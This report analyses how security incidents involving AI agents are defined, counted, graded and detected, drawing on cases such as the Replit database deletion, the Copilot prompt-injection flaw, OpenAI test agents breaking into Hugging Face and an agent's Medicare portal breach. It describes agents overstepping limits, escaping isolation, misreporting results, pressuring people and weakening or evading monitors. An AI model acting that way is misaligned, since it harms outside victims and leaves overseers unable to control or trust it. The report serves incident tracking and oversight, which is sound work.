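# Tracking security incidents involving AI agents: severity, frequency and tolerable risk

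## AI agents, security incidents and the purpose of counting them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, accounts or networks, with limited human direction. A typical agent consists of a language model, a program that passes the model's output to tools, and whatever access its user has granted, such as to a browser, a code editor, a mailbox or sometimes a bank account. Agents' actions sometimes lead to lost data, unauthorised access or other security breaches. Several organisations now keep records of such events, mainly so that engineers can learn from them. The records might also be used to measure how risky agents are.

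### Two cases from 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. He had a code freeze in place, so nobody was supposed to change the live system. The agent ran commands on the live service's database anyway and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), which drew on Lemkin's posts. The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, but most of the details come from Lemkin alone.

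A month earlier, the security start-up Aim Security had published a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant inside Word, Outlook and Teams. Its researchers showed that a crafted email could make Copilot leak a user's data to an outsider. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that it works without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft had known about the flaw since January. It issued a first fix in April, but new problems surfaced in May. By the time of publication, the company said it had closed the flaw and no customers had been harmed, as The Decoder reported.

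*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares these two cases. The registry holds 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026, and one field records whether a real party suffered a real consequence. Replit is classed as realised harm because someone did. Copilot is classed as a capability demonstrated by researchers, with no such consequence, even though a paper on the flaw has "real-world" in its title. Kumar and colleagues also qualify the term "zero-click", since Copilot fetched the hostile email only after the user had made a request of their own.

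The label depends on the consequence, regardless of who caused it. One research demonstration in the registry counts as realised harm because attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

Neither label is quite as firm as it looks. Lemkin recovered his data, so the harm was real but temporary, and a yes-or-no field cannot express that. In the Copilot case the absence of harm rests largely on Microsoft's statement, and a leak that the user never sees is just the sort of event that could leave no complaint behind. Still, the distinction matters a good deal for anyone who counts. Of the 487 records, 285 come from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, and only 5 of those involve realised harm. The other 202 come from attacks in the field and from failures without an attacker, and there the figure is 179. A reader who took all 487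 for accidents would overstate the number of harmful events by a factor of more than two and a half. (Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.)

### How a model error becomes a security event

A person can decline to act on a chatbot's mistaken text, but an agent may act on its own mistake before anyone can step in. In a comment on the US government's use of agents, the think tank FDD (2026) describes this as a change from manipulated outputs to manipulated actions.

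The Replit case shows the mechanism most clearly. The model produced a destructive command, which by itself is only text, and a tool passed it to a database. The agent's credentials (its keys and permissions) gave it access to the production database as well as the development copy. Lemkin had also delegated authority to the agent, so it could issue commands within the coding task without asking him to approve each one. Without the tool, the credentials or the delegated authority, the same model error would not have reached the production database. Masad's remedies are consistent with this. Replit began to separate development from production databases automatically, and it announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not execute. Both changes limit what a bad command can reach, but they don't make the model less likely to choose one.

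The Copilot flaw involved the same elements, except that the error came from outside. Copilot could read the user's data because the user could, and the attacker, who had no such access, used Copilot's. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists excessive tool access, meaning more tools than the task needs, among the causes of agent incidents, and cites this flaw as an example of how an attacker can exploit it. Excessive access can also cause incidents without an attacker. In another of the paper's examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer changed the system until the machine no longer worked.

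Access of this kind also makes an event harder to stop. Participants at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that cutting off a single machine may not contain an agent connected to several services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Harm also doesn't require a break-in, and no one has reported one at Replit. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes that a technically secure system can still do harm through an unsafe decision.

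### Incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

An incident is an event in which an agent's action, or an attack on or through an agent, breaches security or causes harm. This definition is broader than the OECD's, whose wording Ezell and colleagues adopt. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm has occurred, and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Legal definitions of a reportable incident are narrower still.

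A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Aim Security found one in Copilot. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. If a criminal had sent such an email to a Copilot user and a filter had caught it, that would have been a near miss. Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, of Leiden University, find it unclear what counts as a near miss in cybersecurity. They propose four categories, based on whether a person or a system stopped the attack and whether the intervention was active or passive.

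There is a practical reason to keep vulnerabilities separate from incidents and near misses. Incidents and near misses happen at a particular time, so they can be counted per month or per thousand tasks, whereas a vulnerability persists until somebody removes it. Sean McGregor, who directs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, told the NIST workshop how the project had settled on its name. One candidate was "Vulnerabilities, threats, hazards", which his slide in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) rejects as "not event-y". The number in that title is a count of reports, and several reports can cover the same incident. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, for example, lists five reports on the Replit deletion and treats them as one incident.

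### Control incidents and adversary-directed incidents

In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed and that breach the limits set for it. The Replit deletion is an example, because the agent acted against its user's orders and no attacker was involved. In an adversary-directed incident, an attacker steers the agent, often by prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. For example, an agent might leak data because it followed instructions in a hostile email.

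On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the agencies' official definition of an "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence, the term that an executive order tells agencies to use for AI. The agent's actions must be uninstructed, and the agencies count an adversary's instruction as an instruction, so the definition excludes prompt injection. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but an event can be both if an agent breaks into somebody else's system. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident, although an incident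 was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls this exclusion a blind spot for the businesses that end up as victims. He has a point, since a leak of customer data harms a company just as much when someone directed the agent to cause it. But there is a good case for counting adversary-directed incidents and control incidents separately when measuring risk, because a combined total would not show which kind had caused a rise. The number of adversary-directed incidents depends on how many people attack agents and how much they stand to gain, while the number of control incidents depends on how much work agents do and how well their developers have built and confined them.

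Testing has a similar gap. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents, involve an attacker's instructions. Their own registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still cause harm without an attacker, for example by deleting a database during a code freeze.

### From a count to an expected loss

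A count of incidents becomes a measure of risk only in combination with two other quantities. Severity is how bad an incident was, or could have been, on a stated scale. Exposure is the amount of agent activity in which an incident could have occurred, for instance the number of runs, tasks or agent-hours. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. Then:

**expected loss per period = exposure per period × incident rate × mean severity**

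Suppose a company gives its agents 20,000 tasks a month, one task in 5,000 leads to an incident, and an incident costs $3,000 on average (these numbers are invented). The company should expect 20,000 × 1/5,000 = 4 incidents a month, costing a total of 4 × $3,000 = $12,000.

For a past month, the formula gives the correct total if the inputs are right. Using it to forecast next month assumes that the incident rate and mean severity will stay the same. The mean is more likely to mislead, because a single large incident can dominate it. For example, three of the four incidents might have cost $500 each and the fourth $10,500, which also comes to $12,000. In a month without the large incident, the same agents doing the same work would appear to cost $1,500. The formula also needs a measure of severity that can be added and averaged, such as dollars or hours of lost service. Grades such as "high"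 don't allow this, which is one of the difficulties with severity scales.

If the company triples its use of agents to 60,000 tasks while the incident rate halves to one in 10,000, it should expect 6 incidents and a loss of $18,000. The company loses more money than before even though each task is safer. McGregor raises the same issue with self-driving cars, which operate more widely than before and, he says, are getting safer per mile. He wants to ask whether AI in general is becoming safer on a "miles traveled basis". Someone deciding whether to give an agent one more task needs the rate, but an insurer or regulator will care at least as much about the total.

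### Trust, trustworthiness and tolerable risk

Trust is the willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is how far the system merits that reliance. One can change without the other, as Lemkin's week with Replit illustrates. He first believed the agent's output about the lost data, which was more trust than it deserved, and he later told Fortune that he should have challenged it. On 18 July he wrote "I will never trust Replit again", in a post that NDTV reproduces. By 23 July, after Replit had announced new safeguards, he was describing the episode as a step on a long journey and expected such tools to be good enough eventually. His trust collapsed and partly recovered within five days, although neither he nor his readers had learned in that time how often the agent deletes databases.

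Public bodies have an interest in whether AI agents are trustworthy and in whether the public trusts them. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST has said that its incident practices could reinforce public confidence in AI development. Whether that would be good depends on whether the practices also make agents more trustworthy.

A tolerable risk is one that people accept in return for a benefit, provided that someone monitors it and reduces it where practicable. Whether a risk is tolerable depends on more than the expected loss. The invented company might gladly accept a loss of $12,000 a month if its agents saved it $120,000, but it would be foolish to do so if they saved only $10,000. It also matters who bears the harm. The Mitiga co-founder estimates that about half of the unauthorised actions that AI laboratories disclosed between July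 and October 2026 reached an outside party, and outsiders may get none of the benefit. People will not tolerate some events, however rare. Masad called the deletion of production data "unacceptable" and said that it "should never be possible", and for that kind of event the response was to remove the access. For other events, an organisation can set a limit in advance, called its risk tolerance, beyond which it must act.

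### The proposal and the steps it requires

This report examines the proposal that people could use a record of security incidents to decide how far to rely on AI agents and to judge when the risk has become too high. The proposal is appealing because the frequency and severity of incidents are evidence of trustworthiness, which nobody can observe directly, and they would be a better guide than the memory of one alarming week in July.

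Existing records are some way from this. Kumar and colleagues state that their registry has no exposure figures and that none of its counts estimates how often agents fail. The registry counts the Replit deletion as one incident, for example, but does not record how many sessions the same agent ran without deleting anything. Even the number of incidents is open to dispute. For July to October 2026, the Mitiga co-founder counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but his own tally is more than 80.

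To get from an event to a judgement about risk, people have to take a number of steps, and a mistake in an early one carries through to the end:

1. Decide whether the event is an incident, and whether it is one incident or several.
2. Detect it and report it.
3. Grade its severity.
4. Divide the number of incidents by exposure to obtain a rate.
5. Compare the rate with earlier periods and with other sources.
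6. Estimate the risk of rare, severe incidents, using minor ones and near misses where the record contains few or no severe ones.
7. Allow for the incentives of those who disclose, before taking the count as evidence of trustworthiness.
8. Set the result against a limit on risk, and act if it exceeds the limit.
9. Take account of how the public responds, which may have little to do with the rate.

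## Deciding what counts as one incident

An incident record's definition of an incident determines which events it includes, and its counting unit determines how much each event adds to the total. The unit could be the event, the agents that took part or the organisations harmed. This choice matters more for AI agents than for most other sources of accidents, because many copies of an agent can run at once and act together. A break-in at the company Hugging Face in July 2026 can count as one incident, as about 700 or, under some legal definitions, quite possibly as none.

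### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had reduced the models' refusals of such tasks and put the agents in an isolated environment that was not meant to let them reach the general internet, according to SC Media's *Seven controls enterprise teams need in place*. The agents reached it anyway and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They got into internal infrastructure before Hugging Face contained the intrusion. Dandotia's *When the agent escapes* reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a more capable model that it had not.

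OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. Dandotia recounts that the company went to the police before learning that an AI company's models were responsible. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that the attackers were probably its own agents, and said so publicly the next day.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Dandotia and SC Media, which follows OpenAI's account, write that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, whereas METR concluded that they attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. None of the definitions below depends on the agents' purpose,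 so this disagreement doesn't affect the count.

### The wording of the definitions

Public databases define incidents broadly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AI Incident Database's definition as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. Since the harm need only be alleged, the editors can add an event before anyone has proved what happened. The AIAAIC Repository, another public database, also accepts events that could have caused harm but didn't. However, its definition covers only events that become public, so it excludes any agent failure that a company keeps secret.

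The OECD's definition of 2024 is narrower. It covers an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems leads to harm, directly or indirectly. Four kinds of harm qualify:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
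- harm to property, communities or the environment

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act has a similar but stricter list for a "serious incident". A death qualifies, but other harm to health must be serious, as must harm to property or the environment. Disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. Infringements of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights don't have to be serious to qualify. The list doesn't mention labour rights, intellectual property or communities. The definition also relies on the word "incident", which, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, neither the EU nor the two American states discussed below define.

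California's SB 53, a law for developers of the most powerful ("frontier") AI models, uses the term "critical safety incident" for any of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or modification, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
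- deception by a frontier model against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation meant to elicit it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

Theft of weights or loss of control qualifies under the law only if somebody is hurt, and a paraphrase that omits this condition makes the law sound far broader than it is. The law also defines catastrophic risk partly by size, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". Whether harm reaches that threshold therefore depends on what counts as one incident.

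The final amended version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's term and definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars in damage. Descriptions of the law that still use those figures to define a safety incident are out of date.

The three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) count an event as an "SI control incident" only if one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task, or the means of human oversight. These limits may be explicit or implicit, National Law Review reports, so an agent can breach a limit that the operator never wrote down. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery. They call an event that fell just short of this a "near-miss".

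This change is recent. An earlier CISA exercise, held at a Microsoft site in Virginia, used a definition that SecurityWeek quotes as covering threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, other systems it enables or creates, and the information stored on them. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides from May 2026, still matched the working definition to AI as "victim or target". Hugging Face certainly suffered a cybersecurity incident, but under such a definition the role of OpenAI's agents would not have made it an AI incident.

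### Applying the definitions to Hugging Face

The table compares the definitions on four points and gives an interpretation of the Hugging Face case under each definition. The interpretation covers only whether the event fits the wording, not whether anyone had a legal duty to report it.

| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Must the agent have acted unprompted? | Do tests count? | Is there a size threshold? | Hugging Face intrusion |
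|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | No, near harm is enough | No | Yes | No | Fits |
| OECD | Yes | No | Yes, if they cause harm | No | Fits if the break-in counts as a listed harm |
| EU "serious incident" | Yes | No | Mostly not before release | Yes, except for fundamental rights | Doubtful |
| California and New York "critical safety incident" | Yes, except for deception | No | Yes, except deception that the test is meant to elicit | Yes | Fits only if the agents deceived OpenAI |
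| US agencies' "SI control incident" | No | Yes | Yes, they are the main subject | "Significant" actions | Fits |

**Harm.** The OECD's list doesn't include break-ins, so a break-in at Hugging Face would have to count as harm to the company's property or as a breach of legal obligations, for example because it exposed personal data. Property harm would be harder to show under the EU's wording, which requires the harm to be serious. These lists suit injuries and power cuts better than computer intrusions, where the loss is often staff time and uncertainty about what the intruder saw.

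In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access, and in some runs they acted against real projects and people. One tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece that treats the episode as a near miss. Under the OECD's terms it would be a hazard. Under the US agencies' definition it is very likely a full control incident, because the agents had already overstepped their task and harm isn't required. The same event can therefore be correctly recorded as an incident in one source and a near miss in another. Anyone who adds up near misses from several sources has to check whether each source uses the term for events without harm or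 events without a breach.

**Prompting.** Only the US agencies require that nobody directed the action, which excludes some very costly events. Dandotia describes a January attack on Step Finance, a cryptocurrency portfolio manager. After attackers compromised executives' devices, the platform's trading agents moved about $27 million in tokens, of which the company recovered about $4.7 million. The loss is clearly harm to property, but it doesn't count as a control incident under the agencies' requirement if the attackers steered the agents.

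The Hugging Face agents also had instructions. OpenAI had told them to solve a problem that called for hacking, and they were pursuing that goal when they broke in. The event counts as uninstructed only if we judge the particular action, attacking an outside company, rather than the goal behind it. This is surely the right reading, since otherwise any agent with a goal could be said to be following instructions. But under this reading, people can disagree about what an operator directed when the task is vaguely worded.

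**Tests.** The US practices mainly cover training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA describing their subject as "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". By contrast, Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts testing before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is far from clear how this exemption would apply to a supposedly isolated test that spilled over into another company, with one of the two models already released.

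California excludes only deception that an evaluation was meant to elicit. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion might not apply. But the clause would still require evidence of increased catastrophic risk and deception against the developer, and an unauthorised message board does not necessarily involve deception.

A test is worth counting as an incident once it affects people who had not volunteered for it, as this one affected Hugging Face. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, quoted by Dandotia, called the event "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". It is also worth labelling as a test, because the behaviour of an agent with its refusals reduced is weak evidence of how often the version on sale would do the same. Eurasia Review gives a similar warning about the British results, which came from agents with some safeguards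 disabled.

A size threshold keeps trivial events out of a record, but it also removes minor events that might give early warning. The Hugging Face intrusion is "significant" on any reading, but the word will be harder to apply to an agent that sends one unauthorised email. Two operators could disagree in good faith about whether that email belongs in the record. Grading such differences is a question of severity.

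### Why an attacker's instructions count as instructions

The US agencies don't count prompt injection as a control incident because the agent has done what somebody told it to do. They also exclude the actions of a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. National Law Review describes the test as whether "the agent itself departed from its mandate".

Part of the reason for counting prompt injections separately is administrative. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for building AI into the "existing incident response doctrine" (quoted in *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon's 2026 slides for NIST). That doctrine already covers attacks on computer systems, and a prompt injection is such an attack. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A of its guidance for cybersecurity incidents involving AI, a possible Part B for misuse and malfunction, and separate principles for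 highly capable agents that exceed their task. Under this plan, prompt injections would still count as incidents, but they would fall under Part A, separate from misuse and malfunction.

A single category would also lump together events that need different remedies. After a control incident, the practices advise an operator to investigate similar agents for the same failure. If it happened during training, the operator should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect in future. This makes sense when the fault may lie in what the model has learned. If a hostile email caused the event, it is more urgent to find the sender and stop the agent from treating incoming text as instructions.

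The main practical objection is that investigators often don't know the cause when they have to choose the category. An expert at BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security, makes this argument in a sponsored article that Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises. He argues that the agent's intent is usually unknown at the time of an incident, and that the investigator has only an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions. BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in directing attention to identities, but the Hugging Face case supports the point. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an automated attacker had been in its systems, and it responded as the victim of a crime. By 21 July the same event counted as a control incident, although nothing had changed at Hugging Face.

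Some cases stay unclear even after study. Kumar and colleagues marked the agent's causal role as debatable in 113 of the 487 records in their registry. The possible roles were acting, being the target, and producing output that a person acted on. This suggests that disputes about causes are common, although the US agencies draw a slightly different distinction. Some events will also be mixed, as when an attacker tells an agent to copy one file and the agent then also deletes a backup that nobody had mentioned.

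The objection shows that the distinction comes too late to decide whether an event enters the record, not that it is wrong. Record keepers could log events first and sort them by cause later, allowing "unknown" as a cause and dating each change of label. Recent months would then always contain some unsorted events, and readers should expect the totals for each cause to change.

Sorting first is riskier, because an event can be left out of every category's count. *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, a commentary in Global Security Mag, describes agents that set up a lasting, unauthorised communication channel. It claims OpenAI first classed the event as a misaligned model rather than a security incident, so it became known only when researchers published their findings. The commentary promotes tighter access controls and is weak evidence of OpenAI's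 reasoning, but the mechanism it describes is plausible. A company with separate teams for security and model behaviour might leave an event out of both teams' incident counts.

### One event, 700 agents or 17,000 actions

After deciding that an event qualifies, trackers still have to decide how many incidents to count it as. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the highest possible count is more than 17,000 times the lowest.

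| Unit | Count | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Event or campaign | 1 | One connected attack |
| Organisations breached | 1, or 2 including OpenAI | SC Media and Dandotia name only Hugging Face as an outside victim |
| Models | 2 | Dandotia |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 | METR |
| Agents that used the unauthorised board | about 1,200 | METR |
| Recorded actions | more than 17,000 | Dandotia |

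Counting incidents by agent instead of by event can make a single event dominate a record. The Hugging Face intrusion is one of the roughly 30 disclosed accounts that the Mitiga co-founder counts in TechRadar, so it makes up about 3% of the total when counted by event. If we assume, only for the arithmetic, that each of the other 29 involved a single agent, then counting by agent would make Hugging Face 700 of 729 incidents, or 96%, and a chart of incidents per month would show little except July.

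The 700 agents that joined the attack don't represent 700 separate failures, because they ran on the same two models in the same test and exchanged messages, so what one did could influence the rest. A single stronger barrier around the test might have stopped them all. The figure is still worth recording because it indicates the scale of the attack, and because some 500 other agents used the board without joining in, which OpenAI presumably wants to understand.

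Runs are a better unit when they are separate from one another. In the British tests, 10 of 122 runs contained unauthorised activity, with 19 related actions in total. Counting these as one incident would hide that the behaviour recurred. But the 10 failures were not fully independent, because the runs shared a task design that left room for such behaviour.

Actions are the least stable unit for counting incidents. In BeyondTrust research cited by Lebanon24, coding agents sought to run about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to about 132,000 requests, or nearly ten commands per request. An agent that splits its work into smaller steps would appear to have more incidents, even if it did nothing worse.

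For those affected, the natural unit is the number of victims, but counting them requires deciding how indirect an effect can be. The TechRadar article lists 15 systems that installed the same malicious package, including a security vendor's. These may belong to fewer than 15 organisations, since some could own several. At Hugging Face, a strict count of outside organisations gives one, while a looser count might include the owners of any stolen credentials, or customers who had to check their own data. Notification under the US practices is fairly broad, since an operator should also tell third parties whose systems an agent exploited on the way to its final target.

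Vulnerabilities are a poor substitute for any of these, because one flaw can lead to many break-ins and a break-in can involve several flaws, as this one did.

The event is the most defensible unit for measuring how often agents fail, provided that the record also lists the agents, runs and organisations involved. Readers can then recalculate the total in another unit. A reader who sees only a total of 700 can't tell whether the failures all happened in one week or steadily over two years.

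### Merging and splitting reports

Counting by event requires rules for deciding which reports describe the same event, and Kumar and colleagues publish theirs. They count registry records, each of which can stand for one event, a campaign, a coordinated security advisory or a distinct vulnerability. They combine several reports of one event into one record, and they count a campaign as one record even if it leaves many malicious files behind. A disclosed vulnerability and a later attack that uses it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question of whether harm occurred. For instance, if criminals had later stolen data through the 2025 Copilot flaw, the theft would have been a second record.

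To find duplicates, Kumar and colleagues looked for identical identifiers, shared sources or quotations, matching vendors and dates, and similar titles. A curator then reviewed every proposed match. Human review matters in a case like Hugging Face. The company made its first announcement before anyone had identified OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI's announcement five days later was about its own models. A program that compared vendors and dates could easily have recorded two incidents, an attack on Hugging Face and an escape at OpenAI. The later reports from OpenAI and METR could then have been filed under either one.

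Other collections also group reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes voluntary reports from aviation staff, combines several accounts of one occurrence, and the OECD's AI incident monitor clusters news articles. Grouping prevents press attention from inflating a count, but it doesn't correct for events that nobody reported.

Splitting events into separate incidents is harder, and Sidhu and colleagues list it among the field's open problems. They ask when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments. One workable rule would be to start an incident at the first out-of-bounds action and end it when the operator has verified that containment works again. The US practices already recommend this verification before agents resume. Anything in between with the same operator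 and the same cause would belong to the same incident. A later recurrence would be a new incident, because it shows that the repair failed. An operator who never verifies containment could have one endless incident under this rule, so each record would also need a time limit.

Under this rule, the Hugging Face intrusion and the unauthorised message board count as one incident, because the board arose in the same test and agents that used it carried out the attack. Someone counting more strictly could reasonably treat them as two. The board was itself a breach of isolation, and it involved about 500 agents that never attacked anybody. Even if no agent had attacked Hugging Face, the board would have qualified as a control incident, or at least a near-miss.

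Differences in what counts as one incident may explain part of the gap between the roughly 30 disclosed accounts in TechRadar and its author's own tally of more than 80. He draws on "lab reports and documented instances", and one report can describe many instances. The British tests alone could add 1, 10 or 19 to a tally, depending on the unit counted. Unless he publishes his list, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from events the companies left out and how much comes from dividing events more finely. Kumar and colleagues merged 602 candidates into 487 records and kept a list of every merge so that others can check the decisions and recount.

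## How incidents are detected and reported

For an event to enter a public record, somebody has to log what the agent did, notice that it was out of bounds, judge how serious it was, tell the people affected, report it to an authority if the law requires it, and make it public. A failure at any of these steps can keep the event out of the record, and details can be lost even when the event is recorded. A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 went through nearly all of these steps, and the government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it.

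### The Medicare portal case

Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a research task about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes aggregate statistics from Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and internal files there.

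Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses the released documents to date the events that followed. The table gives Australian dates. Sources that put the breach on 18 June are consistent with the table, because it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal between about 4 and 5 am | 0 |
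| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and take the portal offline | 88 |
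| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises and gives a fuller account | 102 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to tell the agency. The public learned of it 14 days later. The consequences seem to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor". The case is a useful test of reporting because the harm was too small to reveal the breach.

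### What the logs need to contain

Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of information that an investigator needs to explain an agent incident:

- activity logs, which cover what the agent received and did, including the user's prompts and the model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before acting)
- documentation of the AI system and access to it, so that investigators can examine its training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools
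- information about the tools that the agent used

Investigators need all three because the same behaviour can have several causes. In one of the paper's examples, a customer-support agent sometimes gives generic advice instead of looking at the customer's past orders. The conversation alone would suggest that the model had ignored the orders. Information about the tool would show that the order database sometimes rejects requests because it has received too many. In the Medicare case, the prompt could show what OpenAI had asked for, the chain of thought might show whether the agent had recognised that it was being refused, and the system documentation could show which safeguards were missing.

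An agent's chain of thought may not reveal its misconduct, though. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. Investigators therefore also need a record of actions that doesn't depend on the agent's own text. The Mitiga co-founder argues in TechRadar that the best record is the log of the system that received the agent's requests, since the agent doesn't write it. He notes that agents have weakened their own monitors.

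In the Medicare case, OpenAI had the record of the agent's run, and Services Australia had the server's logs. Services Australia staff reviewed the logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI said. They could not have learned from the logs what task the agent was working on, or perhaps even that the visitor was an agent.

In their October 2026 practices, the US agencies ask operators to keep more than a transcript. According to National Law Review, the records include time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs, copies of the model and its test environment, and the actions and tool calls that the system rejected. Rejected calls matter for counting near misses because, if a permission check stops an agent from opening a forbidden file, the rejected call may be the only sign of the attempt.

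Information that nobody logged usually can't be recovered. Participants at NIST's May workshop pointed out that an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators can't rely on running the task again to see what happened, according to ExecutiveGov. But detailed logs also contain customers' data, company secrets and sometimes passwords. Participants identified this conflict between preserving evidence and protecting information but didn't resolve it, MeriTalk reports. OpenAI still had the transcripts of its June runs in August, but a company that deleted its transcripts after 30 days for good privacy reasons would have been unable to search them.

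### Detection

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government detected the Medicare breach as it happened. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. The company began that review after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and without that intrusion the Medicare breach might not have been found. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach.

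Searching old runs is a valuable way to find incidents, but it finds only what the searchers look for. Anthropic has scanned its transcripts, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company was now reviewing its tests back to November 2025. Such searches may add incidents to months that had appeared to have few or none.

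Incidents are hard to detect as they happen. Ordinary security tools monitor networks, devices and accounts, and participants at the NIST workshop warned that these tools may miss prompt injections, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by an agent. An agent that deletes a database with valid credentials looks much like an employee who does the same on purpose. A monitor needs information about the agent's task to distinguish the two.

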